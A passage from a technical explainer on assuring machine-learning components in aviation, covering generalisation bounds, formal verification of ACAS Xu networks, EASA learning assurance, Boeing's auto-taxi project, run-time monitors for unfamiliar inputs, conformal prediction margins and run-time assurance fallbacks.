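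The limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a fleet flies three million hours without a failure, 300 of them in snow. The overall failure rate is at most one in a million hours, but the 300 snow hours only limit the rate in snow to one in 100. If an airline then uses the same system on routes where it snows 10% of the time, the overall rate could be as high as one in 1,000 hours, a thousand times the original limit.

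Simulation can produce the hours much faster. A thousand computers, each simulating flight at 100 times normal speed, would complete three billion hours in about three and a half years. But the resulting upper limit on the failure rate would apply only to the simulator's weather, sensors and runways.

A change to the software also restarts the count unless engineers can show that the change doesn't matter. Such changes include the compression developers often use to fit a network on a small computer. Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* that any change after the network is frozen reopens the whole qualification process.

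### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits a network's error on new data, given its error on data the engineers already have. Score each answer 0 if it is accurate enough and 1 if it isn't. Let R̂ be the average score on N training examples, and R the average the same network would get on an endless supply of new examples. If training chooses from F possible networks, a standard bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

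R ≤ R̂ + √((ln F + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2N)

The square root term accounts for the possibility that a network fits the examples by chance. It shrinks with more data and grows with F, because a procedure that can choose from more networks is more likely to find one that does.

The allowance grows with the size of the network. A network with 10,000 weights, each with 256 possible values, has 256^10,000 possible versions, so ln F is about 55,000. With a million independent training examples and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 17 percentage points, so a training error of 1% guarantees only that the true error is below about 18%. With ten million weights and the same number of examples, the allowance is over 500 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Researchers have found tighter bounds, but this one shows why a network's size is a problem.

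Engineers can avoid the problem by testing the finished network on examples they kept out of training. They then no longer have to allow for the choice between networks, so ln F falls to zero. With 10,000 test examples, the allowance is 1.2 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. If the network makes no errors, the 3/n rule gives a tighter limit of three errors in 10,000.

EASA asks applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" and check them on the test data. Its worked example, a landing guidance system by Daedalean, combines "complexity-based" bounds, which depend on the range of possible networks, with "evaluation-based" bounds, which depend on the test results. The calculation above suggests that most of the useful evidence will come from the evaluation.

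Both approaches assume that the examples are independent and that future inputs come from the same distribution. The bound applies to new inputs from that distribution, but it guarantees little about unfamiliar kinds of input, because a low average error can hide complete failure on snowy runways if they are rare. At a new airport where snow is common, the inputs would come from a different distribution and the bound would no longer apply.

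EASA and Daedalean examined these guarantees in two joint projects between 2019 and 2021. The first used landing guidance as its example and studied generalisation mostly apart from the computers that would run the network. The second used a system that detects other aircraft. Its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), states that an "essential prerequisite" for any guarantee on unseen data is that the inputs in service fit the distribution identified during development. The guarantee therefore depends on run-time monitoring, which checks inputs during the flight.

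Cima and colleagues also warn that developers can invalidate the guarantee by evaluating several models on the test set without careful control. If developers compare 1,000 finished networks on the same 10,000 examples and keep the best, F is 1,000 and the allowance rises from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. If they also use each result to design the next network, this simple correction is no longer valid, because the test set has in effect become training data.

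A low error rate per image does not guarantee a reliable approach, either. If errors are independent and occur on 1% of images, the chance of at least one error in 100 images is 63%. Daedalean's landing system passes the network's estimates through a conventional filter, which combines each new estimate with earlier ones. According to EASA, this keeps the probability of error from building up over time. A filter can smooth out a sudden jump in the runway's estimated position, but it helps much less if the network places a runway corner on the same shadow in every image.

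According to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's notice about the final report, the later MLEAP project studied representative data, generalisation guarantees and robustness as part of the EU's Horizon Europe research programme. The project assessed methods and tools on complex aviation examples. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) wrote in *MLEAP Final Report* that more research was still needed to find practicable ways to comply. EASA's request for a numerical bound is therefore clear, but how an applicant with a large network could provide one is less clear.

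### Proofs about every input in a region

A small example shows how a proof can cover inputs that nobody sampled. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons:

h₁ = φ(2x − 1)

h₂ = φ(1 − 2x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Here φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose y must never exceed 1. Testing a thousand values of x would leave gaps between them, but a program called a solver can divide the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0.5, h₂ is zero and y = 2x − 1. If x is below 0.5, h₁ is zero and y = 1 − 2x. In both cases y is at most 1, and together they cover every possible x. If the limit on y were 0.9, the solver would find a counterexample, such as x = 0.97, where y is 0.94.

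A larger network works the same way. Each neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero, and once the solver has fixed which neurons do which, the remaining problem is linear and easy to check. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so a practical solver must eliminate most of them without examining each one.

The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the advice for a very large number of encounters and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is large for certified airborne computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. The networks also produce advice for every encounter that falls between the table's points, even though they were not trained on those encounters.

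Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined these networks in *Reluplex* (2017), which is also the name of their solver. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights. It takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the two speeds. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

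Reluplex first leaves out the neurons' on-or-off conditions and searches for inputs and outputs that satisfy the linear equations but violate the desired property. It then repairs the neurons whose values are inconsistent, splitting a neuron into two cases only when repeated repairs fail. If no consistent solution exists, the property holds throughout the region.

The researchers wrote ten properties. One was that the network should never choose "clear of conflict" whenever another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft at high speed. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied.

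Another property required that "clear of conflict" not get the worst of the five scores when a much slower aircraft was more than nine nautical miles away. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked, where the network would call for an unnecessary turn. A test might have missed these inputs, and the solver gave engineers exact values to investigate. For some other properties, it ran out of time on particular networks, which left open whether the property held.

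These proofs have limits even for the regions they cover. Each proof concerns one piece of advice, so it does not establish that a sequence of correct-looking turns keeps two aircraft apart. Each also assumes the inputs are correct. If a faulty sensor reports that the other aircraft is on the left when it is on the right, the network can respond exactly as proved and still advise a turn towards it. A proof about exact arithmetic also may not hold on an airborne computer that rounds its numbers.

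Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. The best entrants in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, can now settle nearly all of the ACAS Xu questions within a couple of minutes each. By 2025 the competition also included image networks with millions of weights. Those problems are manageable largely because the regions of inputs being checked are small, typically one image plus slight changes to its pixels. Most neurons stay either on or off throughout such a region, so the solver has far fewer cases to consider. The largest network a tool can handle therefore depends heavily on the size of the region.

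### Why a runway image is harder

Upper and lower limits on five numbers are enough to describe an ACAS Xu region. A landing system would need something like "every image containing a runway", which nobody can write as limits on pixels, because the same pixel may be white paint in one image and dark tarmac in another. If engineers had an exact formula for which combinations of pixels form a runway, they could use it to find runways instead of the network.

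Starting from a known image and enlarging the region does not solve the problem. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every pixel can change by up to 0.5, the region around any image includes a grey image with every pixel at 0.5. Two photographs with runways in different places would both have that grey image in their regions, so the network would have to report two different positions for the same image, which no network can do.

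A much smaller tolerance avoids this contradiction but excludes ordinary changes. If the camera image shifts sideways by one pixel, the brightness of a pixel at the edge of a white stripe can change from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A person would hardly notice, but the new image would be far outside a tolerance of 0.01. The proof would cover slight sensor noise around one photograph but not the view a moment later.

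Engineers could instead define the region by the aircraft's position and use a program to draw what the camera would see. A solver could then consider every position within, say, ten metres of the planned path. However, the proof would apply only to the drawn images, so it would not cover anything the program leaves out, such as worn paint or a lorry on the runway.

Proofs about small changes can still be useful. EASA and Collins Aerospace ran a joint project, ForMuLA, on using formal methods to meet EASA's stability objectives, which require that small changes in the data or the input do not greatly change the result. Formal methods are well suited to proving this, and such a proof can rule out erratic behaviour around the inputs that engineers chose, but not mistakes on a kind of input they overlooked.

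### Learning assurance

Test results, bounds and proofs all depend on correct data and requirements. If the image labels placed every runway corner two metres too far left, a network could reproduce the mistake and pass its test. EASA's learning assurance is meant to find such errors through the development process. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition, which covers planned actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs, generalises and resists disturbances well enough.

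Conventional development follows a V, with design on the way down and verification on the way up. The first EASA-Daedalean project added a second V for data and training, which makes a W. Cima and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component, based on those for the whole system.
2. They collect, label and divide the data into training, validation and test sets.
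3. They choose how to measure performance, which kinds of model to try and which computers to use.
4. They train candidate models and select one using the validation data.
5. They evaluate that model on the test data and pass its known failures to the safety assessment.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted model's accuracy, speed and use of memory.
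8. An independent check establishes whether the data met the requirements and whether developers used them correctly.
9. Engineers verify that the component meets the requirements from the first step.

A bound proved for the original model may not apply after the conversion in step 6. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the model is moved to the aircraft.

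EASA's example of the Daedalean landing system illustrates some of this work. Separate groups created the training and test sets, and nobody labelled the test images until the test phase, so developers could not tune the network to them. Several people labelled images independently. Daedalean also retrained the network on different subsets of the data to check that it didn't depend heavily on any small part of the data. It then compared the network's performance on runways from its training with its performance on unfamiliar ones. That comparison is especially relevant to untested inputs, because a network can do well on familiar runways by memorising them.

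Other parts of the example are weaker. Under the objective for robustness in adverse conditions, EASA cites heat maps and an analysis of how the network's errors affect the estimated position. A heat map can show that the network relies on a nearby building, but engineers would have to measure the error in haze or rain to know how well the system copes. The flight tests also used ordinary graphics processors instead of certified hardware because time was short, so they are evidence about the method but could not complete step 7 for a real product.

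The example nevertheless concludes that Daedalean could fully meet the objectives without an additional layer of protection, which is an optimistic reading of a demonstration project. Valentin and colleagues propose adding evidence from inside the network, but they wrote in 2026 that the technical means of providing it "remain an open problem".

### Boeing's auto-taxi project

Boeing and EASA applied the guidance to an experimental system that would drive an airliner between the gate and the runway. Boeing describes the project as a way to test future requirements for learned software, and says that a learned perception part supplies information to a control part. In EASA's description, the system would listen to the ground controller, repeat the instruction back, plan a route, show it to the crew, and operate the thrust, steering and brakes once they approved it. A laser scanner would detect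 obstacles, and Boeing planned to add cameras to identify them.

Combining the laser scanner with the cameras could make the aircraft rely less on the learned part. A laser scanner can detect a solid object ahead without recognising it, so the aircraft could stop even if the object appears in none of the training images. The cameras would help with harder judgements, such as whether a vehicle is about to move.

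Boeing used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that treats the aircraft, crew and controllers as connected control loops and looks for dangerous commands. Engineers ask, for example, what would happen if the system released the brakes too early or failed to apply them. The analysis produced a preliminary list of responsibilities. Pilots must decide whether the conditions suit the system, and the airline must supply accurate airport maps.

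A pilot can see fog or snow and decide not to use auto-taxi, but cannot tell whether the network has encountered a particular kind of de-icing truck. Either someone has to determine that before the flight, or the system has to detect that the truck is unfamiliar while the aircraft is taxiing.

The project also found a problem with EASA's classification. Boeing placed the system at Level 2A, where the crew keeps full authority. But the system would read back the controller's instruction without waiting for a pilot's approval, which gives it some authority and fits Level 2B. The published reasoning is that a system belongs at the level it matches most closely, so one such feature need not move it up. This sensibly avoids classifying a whole system by a minor function, but a wrong readback is not always minor, because if the controller misses the error, the crew may be the last people able to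 catch it.

Warwick reported in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing had demonstrated learned taxi and runway-safety systems, and had tested the taxi system in May 2025 on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. According to Boeing (2025), the team digitally recreated normal airport activity because the test site was much less busy than a real airport. Engineers in a trailer typed the controller's instructions and sent them to the aircraft, where the crew confirmed them and either taxied by hand or switched on auto-taxi. This part of the trial therefore did not test whether software could understand a controller over a noisy radio, and the simulated traffic represented ordinary conditions.

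Boeing presented the project, under the name BEACON, at a conference in August 2025, according to the agenda from EASA (2025). EASA had promised a report at the end of the contract, but the public accounts so far describe the design and demonstrations and do not appear to include error rates or a generalisation bound. Those figures would matter even for a slow-moving aircraft. If the system detected every obstacle in 300 independent encounters, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in 100 under the 3/n rule.

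## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in flight

The guarantees engineers calculate before a flight depend on a run-time monitor, which checks the learned component during the flight and can reject its output. The monitor has to rely on indirect signs of trouble, which designers can look for in the operating conditions, the raw input, the network's internal values or its output.

### Operating conditions

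An ODD monitor compares sensor readings with written limits. The German Aerospace Center tested one on a drone that stood in for an air taxi and carried a neural network to detect people on the landing site, so that the aircraft could abort the landing. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, set the limits at a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical and a position inside a mapped part of the airfield. They made twelve flights, most of them over mannequins, and deliberately broke the limits on some. One flight was at 80 metres, and two others had the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

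Engineers can read and verify such rules, but the rules cover only conditions that somebody wrote down and a sensor can measure. On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of clear tape over the lens to blur the picture. The planned height, speed and camera angle were all within the limits, so those rules gave no reason to reject the blurred images.

### The raw image

Torens and colleagues therefore also measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied its grey levels are) and share of pixels that lie on edges. For each property, they fitted a curve to the values in the training images, and they treated new images whose values fell in the tails of the curve as unfamiliar.

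Cima and colleagues explain that abnormal properties suggest an image is unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar image can also have normal properties. Correcting an image can also hide a problem, because software can brighten a dark picture to the usual average brightness without restoring the detail the camera failed to record.

An autoencoder can respond to more than four properties. It is a network in two halves: an encoder E that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder D that tries to rebuild the image from the list. Developers train both halves on the same kind of images as the main network. The monitor's score for an image x is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the original and those of the rebuilt copy:

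s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

A high score suggests that the autoencoder did not learn to compress images of this kind, but a small object can be present and barely raise the score. Suppose a lorry on the runway covers 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, and the decoder replaces it with tarmac. If each of those pixels is then wrong by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lorry adds 12.5 to the score. If the other 50,000 or so pixels are typically wrong by 0.05 each, they add about 125, so the lorry raises the total by only a tenth. The decoder may also rebuild some unfamiliar scenes well, such as a motorway, which has the same straight edges and smooth surfaces as a runway.

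Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, tried a related monitor on a prototype that taxied an aircraft by camera. They used a variational autoencoder, whose training pushes the compressed numbers z₁ to z_κ towards a bell curve centred on zero, and they scored each image by how close its numbers were to zero:

confidence = exp(−(z₁² + … + z_κ²) ÷ 2κ)

If the numbers follow the bell curve, their squares average about 1, so an ordinary image scores about 0.61. An image whose numbers are all zero scores 1, the maximum, whatever it shows, so the most familiar view does not necessarily score highest. Byun and Rayadurgam found that the scores for four example views, including the end of the runway and a patch of skid marks, roughly matched how common each view was in training. They gave no error rates and wrote that the monitor still needed a method of evaluation.

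*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) describes a later, fuller demonstration. According to Cima and colleagues, it also checked the aircraft's position with GPS and inertial sensors, and used a conventional image-processing program to detect the same centreline as the network. The designers kept the autoencoder but did not treat it as a trusted component or rely on it to enforce safety.

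### The network's internal values

A monitor can also examine the features h, the list of numbers that the main network computes from the image shortly before its output. Engineers record h for the training images and calculate the average μ and a table Σ of how the features vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance of a new image's features from that average:

s(x) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

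Σ matters because features are often correlated. If two features each have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they nearly always rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their scores are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second point scores higher because its values are an unusual combination, though each is unremarkable on its own. Torens and colleagues applied the same formula to their four image properties.

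This monitor misses anything that the main network discards before computing h. A network trained to find runway edges may produce nearly the same features with or without a lorry on the tarmac, because its training did not reward telling the two apart. The OOMS monitor of Valentin and colleagues is the same type. It is meant to detect images that look valid and produce a confident output but lack the features the network relies on.

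### The output

The simplest score uses the network's own confidence. A network that chooses between classes converts its raw scores v into proportions that add up to 1, and the monitor rejects the answer if the largest proportion is too small:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

s(x) = 1 − max pᵢ

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 94%. An unfamiliar image that doubles all three scores raises the confidence to 99.7%, although the network has had no more training on such images. Checking for low confidence therefore misses confident mistakes, which are the most dangerous kind. Cima and colleagues note that modern networks are often badly calibrated even on familiar data. Developers can rescale the confidence to match the accuracy on a validation set, but this does not ensure that it will be accurate for images unlike those in the set.

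*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) describes a better output check for a network that locates the corners of a runway. The researchers trained the network to give an expected error σ along with each coordinate. They warn that σ can be far too small on unfamiliar images, so they added a test adapted from GPS receivers, which use surplus satellites to find a faulty signal. Their software calculates the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the reported corners, works out where the real corners would appear from there, and adds up the squared differences between the two sets of corners, measured in units of σ. A large total means that the reported corners cannot all belong to a runway of the known shape.

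The four runway corners give eight coordinates, and six are needed to solve for the aircraft's position and attitude, so only two remain for detecting a mistake. If the network puts one corner on a shadow, the corners no longer fit the runway's shape. If it places all four corners ten pixels too far left, a slight change in the estimated attitude can account for nearly all of the shift, and the test passes. The test would also pass if the network had located a parallel runway of the same size.

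### Drones over a city

A monitor that catches more mistakes doesn't always make the aircraft safer. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) studies software that chooses where a failing drone should land in a city. A network labels every pixel as road, building, tree and so on, and the software proposes spots away from roads, cars and buildings. If the monitor rejects every spot, the drone opens its parachute where it is.

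The simplest monitor ran the network again on a high-resolution crop of the proposed spot. On 70 undisturbed images, it rejected 82% of unsafe spots and 11% of safe ones. A stricter version also rejected spots whose label was uncertain, which it measured by running the network ten times with random parts switched off. It rejected 91% of unsafe spots, but also 21% of safe ones, and took about 36 seconds per image. On a hazard scale from 0 to 1, the simple monitor reduced the average hazard of the final choice by 0.144 and the strict one by 0.132. With motion blur, the simple monitor rejected 94% of unsafe spots and half of the safe ones, and reduced the average hazard by only 0.026.

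### Three monitors on one runway detector

Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet later joined Dario in the runway experiment, which similarly judges monitors by their effect on safety. Dario and colleagues trained a small version of YOLOv5, a fast object detector, on the 6,410 LARD images they had selected. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. In 20.2% of these images, the network missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely enough.

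They placed three monitors in series:

1. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of the approach. It had no weather data.
2. The OOD monitor used Torens and colleagues' four image properties, and rejected an image if any one of them was extreme.
3. The OMS monitor used values from the network's last layer. The researchers collected these values for correct detections in training, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of each group. In flight, the monitor would reject a detection whose values fell outside all of these ranges.

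The researchers reported three measures, each as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share the network got right and the monitor rejected. The last column below, calculated from these figures, gives the error rate among the images the monitor accepted.

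| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
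| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that combining monitors yields nearly the sum of their separate gains, and that all three together caught about half of the errors. However, the three also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Almost 18% of the outputs that passed all three monitors were still wrong.

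Most of the improvement came from the OMS monitor. The model was wrong on about 38% of the images OMS rejected, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor, which are barely above the 20% expected from rejecting images at random. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught more errors but also rejected many more correct answers, so the error rate among accepted answers stayed the same. ODD with OMS was therefore the best combination on this test.

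The test suited some monitors better than others. A box that is slightly too large counts as an error at the strict overlap threshold, and no brightness check could predict that. An ODD monitor is also meant to keep the network within its specified conditions, whether or not the network would fail outside them. Still, the OOD monitor rejected 19% of these ordinary images. If the researchers cut off 1% at each end of each property's distribution, their example value, the monitor should have rejected at most 8% of images like those in training. The 22 training runways probably cover too little of the variety among airports.

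### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted all 2,212 images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The table shows the results for the middle level, again as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Network wrong | OOD: errors rejected | OOD: correct answers rejected | OMS: errors rejected | OMS: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 45.1% | 44.6% | 53.7% | 12.8% | 9.0% |
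| Defocus blur | 42.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 3.7% | 14.6% |

The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image with defocus blur or noise, and nearly every one with altered brightness. It let almost no errors through, but it would have left the aircraft without runway detection. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such images are rare. The argument is convincing for a broken camera but less so for fog, where the network was still right on 74% of images. But fog is outside their operational design domain, so the aircraft should not have relied on those images anyway.

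The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor failed to detect frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass. It rejected 19% of the blurred images, the same share as for uncorrupted images, even though the network's errors nearly doubled. The blur moves pixels short distances, so it probably leaves the overall brightness and mix of grey levels almost unchanged.

The OMS monitor performed poorly on noisy images. At the highest noise level, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught about one in seventeen of those errors. One likely reason is that the monitor examines only the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to check when the network misses a runway entirely. The researchers conclude that a simple check on the image should come first and the OMS monitor should handle what remains. They also conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct answers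 for safety-critical use.

### A margin with a guarantee

Conformal prediction enlarges every answer until a chosen share of answers contains the truth, rather than trying to identify bad frames. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied it to the box around a runway. Software later in the pipeline looks for the runway's corners only inside this box, so a box that cuts one off can make the position estimate inaccurate.

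Suppose the network puts the left side of the box at pixel 200, and the runway really begins at pixel 192. The side is 8 pixels short, so its score is 8. If the box has room to spare, the score is negative. Researchers calculate the scores for n calibration images that played no part in training, sort them, and take q, the kth smallest, where

k = (1 − α/4)(n + 1), rounded up

They then move the left side outwards by q on every new image, and do the same for the other three sides. Here α is the accepted chance that the enlarged box fails to contain the runway. The guarantee follows in three steps:

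1. Add the new image's unknown score to the n calibration scores. If all n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to n + 1.
2. The side has moved far enough if the new score is no larger than q, which happens when its rank is k or lower. The chance of that is k ÷ (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α/4.
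3. Each side therefore fails with a probability of at most α/4, and the chance that any of the four fails is at most 4 × α/4 = α.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.3, k is 93, so each side is far enough out at least 93% of the time. The proof requires no assumptions about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

Zouzou and colleagues tested two runway detectors, adding margins to the predicted boxes that were either fixed in pixels or proportional to box size. They chose α = 0.3, meaning 70% of the boxes should contain the whole runway, and found that 73.9% to 77.1% did. A rate above 70% is expected because each of the box's four sides is set to succeed 92.5% of the time. All four would succeed together 73% of the time if they were independent, and more often if they tend to fail together. The fixed margins averaged 7 to 9 pixels per side. Without margins, the boxes overlapped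 the runway well but rarely contained all of it. Adding them raised the detectors' scores from about 1% to between 53% and 57% on a precision measure that requires complete containment.

A landing system could not accept 30% failures. A smaller α needs wider margins and more data. Because k cannot exceed n, calibration requires at least 4/α − 1 images, or about four million for a failure rate of one in a million. The guarantee also applies only to boxes that the researchers could pair with a real runway, so it doesn't cover cases where the network misses the runway and there is no box to enlarge.

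The first step of the proof fails when the input is unlike the calibration data. Suppose all the calibration images show clear weather and q is 12 pixels, but in snow the left side of the box is usually 40 pixels short. The new score will then almost always rank highest, so the ranks are no longer equally likely. The software still moves the side by 12 pixels, the box still cuts off part of the runway, and the calculation gives no sign of the error. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on calibration data that match the conditions of use.

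Engineers could use the same reasoning to set a monitor's alarm threshold. If they set it from the scores of familiar images with α = 0.05, the monitor would wrongly flag at most 5% of new familiar images on average. This method could not guarantee how many unfamiliar images the monitor would catch, because engineers have no representative sample of unfamiliar images.

### Why most alarms are false

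A false-alarm rate of 5% is high when bad frames are rare. Assume that a camera produces 100,000 frames, of which 100 are bad, and that a monitor catches 95% of the bad frames and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It raises 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, or 5,090 in total. The chance that any given alarm is real is

P(bad given alarm) = πs ÷ (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of bad frames, s the share of these that the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate. With these figures it is 1.9%. To make half of the alarms real, designers would have to reduce f from 5% to about 0.1%.

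The monitor is still useful for some purposes. Of the 94,910 frames it accepts, five are bad, so the error rate falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. Software that can discard a frame and wait a tenth of a second for the next one may tolerate thousands of false alarms. A pilot warned each time would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

This problem can be hard to see in experiments with many errors. In Dario and colleagues' first test, the answers were wrong for a fifth of the images, and 38% of the OMS monitor's rejections were justified. The monitor rejected about 20% of wrong answers and about 8% of correct ones. At those rates, if one frame in 1,000 produced a wrong answer, the monitor would reject roughly 8,300 of 100,000 frames, and about 20 of those rejections would be justified.

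### Combining successive frames

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several frames to agree. Suppose the software divides the 100,000 frames into groups of five and raises an alarm only if the monitor flags at least three in a group. Suppose also that the bad frames come in 20 complete groups. If the monitor's mistakes are independent from frame to frame, the chance of a false alarm in a good group is

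10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The monitor would raise about 23 false alarms on the 19,980 good groups and almost certainly catch all 20 bad groups, so nearly half of its alarms would be real. Grouping would add a half-second delay at ten frames per second.

Successive frames are rarely independent. Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of network error. In the first, the network fails on an isolated image, and changing a single pixel might correct it, so the next frame will probably be fine. In the second, the aircraft is somewhere the training data covered poorly, and the errors continue until it leaves. The same distinction applies to a monitor's errors.

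Suppose unusual concrete or a low sun makes the monitor flag all five frames in 4% of good groups, and scattered mistakes account for the rest of its 5% false-alarm rate. The vote removes nearly all the scattered mistakes but none of the persistent ones, which leaves about 800 false alarms instead of 23. Missed detections can also persist. If the monitor misses a bad image because it resembles ordinary ones, it will probably miss the next four too.

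Averaging has a similar limit. If the errors in n frames all have the same variance σ², and every pair of them has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between frame errors, ten frames reduce the error only as much as 1.8 independent frames would, and no number of frames can reduce it more than two independent frames would. Conventional tracking filters commonly assume uncorrelated errors, so their uncertainty estimates can be too low. Cima and colleagues recommend measuring errors separately under different operating conditions to find where they persist.

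### When the monitor meets something new

Most of these monitors learn from data themselves, if only by fitting a threshold to the training images. A new situation can therefore make the monitor fail as well as the network, as frosted blur did with the monitor based on the four image properties.

A monitor can flag an unfamiliar input without identifying it. A main network trained on runways tends to treat any input as a runway, while a monitor can reject anything outside the ranges it has recorded. This works only if the unfamiliar input differs in something the monitor measures.

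An error goes undetected only when both the network and the monitor fail, but the same conditions can cause both failures. If the network is wrong on 1% of frames and the monitor misses 5% of errors, one frame in 2,000 contains an undetected error, provided the misses are unrelated to the cause of the error. If most of the network's errors come from low sun, and low sun makes the monitor miss half of them, the rate is closer to one in 200. A monitor trained on the same images as the network, or built on its internal features, is especially likely to share its weaknesses.

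Designers can make shared failures less likely by giving the monitor different information from the learned component, such as a GPS position, which doesn't depend on sunlight, or the known shape of a runway, which doesn't depend on training images. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposed several diverse monitors for the taxiing prototype, all using conventional algorithms that engineers can verify. It also considered whether monitors can be simpler than the learned component they check. They can be simpler when the task is staying on a taxiway, because position is easy to measure. Cima and colleagues point out that recognising another aircraft on the runway may take a system as complex as the one it checks.

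In such cases, they argue, developers would probably get a more reliable aircraft by improving the main system than by adding a complicated monitor. They also note that even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, without making the network work more often. They still consider detecting unfamiliar inputs essential, so they propose treating the monitor as part of the learned system, with similar statistical analysis and the same high assurance level.

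That analysis should include disturbances that the monitor's designers did not prepare for. For example, a separate team could withhold every image with frosted blur until the monitor was finished, then measure how many of the errors on those images it caught. The result would be weak evidence of how the monitor handles disturbances that neither team thought of.

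## Fallbacks and handover at the system's limits

When a monitor rejects a learned component's output, a fallback (simpler software, a fixed procedure or a pilot) has to take over while the aircraft can still recover. There must also be a safe action for the fallback to take.

### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a complex controller flies the aircraft while a simple backup, verified by conventional methods, stands by. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state. If the aircraft is about to leave the range of states from which the backup could recover it, a switch gives control to the backup. Engineers have studied this arrangement since the 1990s, often under the name Simplex architecture.

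Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety proof covers only the monitor, the switch and the backup. Engineers can replace the main controller without repeating the proof, however complicated the new one is, which makes run time assurance attractive for neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, because one that kept triggering the backup would be of little use and every switch to the backup adds a chance of failure.

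The monitor has to check whether the backup could still recover the aircraft from its present state, because waiting until the aircraft has broken a limit can be too late. An aircraft 50 feet above the ground and descending at 6,000 feet per minute hasn't hit anything yet, but it will in half a second, and no backup can prevent that.

### When to switch

Suppose an aircraft is descending at v feet per second over flat ground, and the backup recovers by pulling up. The aircraft loses height in two stages:

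1. The sensors, the computer and the controls take t seconds to respond. The aircraft keeps descending at v, so it loses vt feet.
2. The pull-up then reduces the descent rate by a feet per second every second. The descent stops after v/a seconds, during which the average rate is v/2, so the aircraft loses another v²/2a feet.

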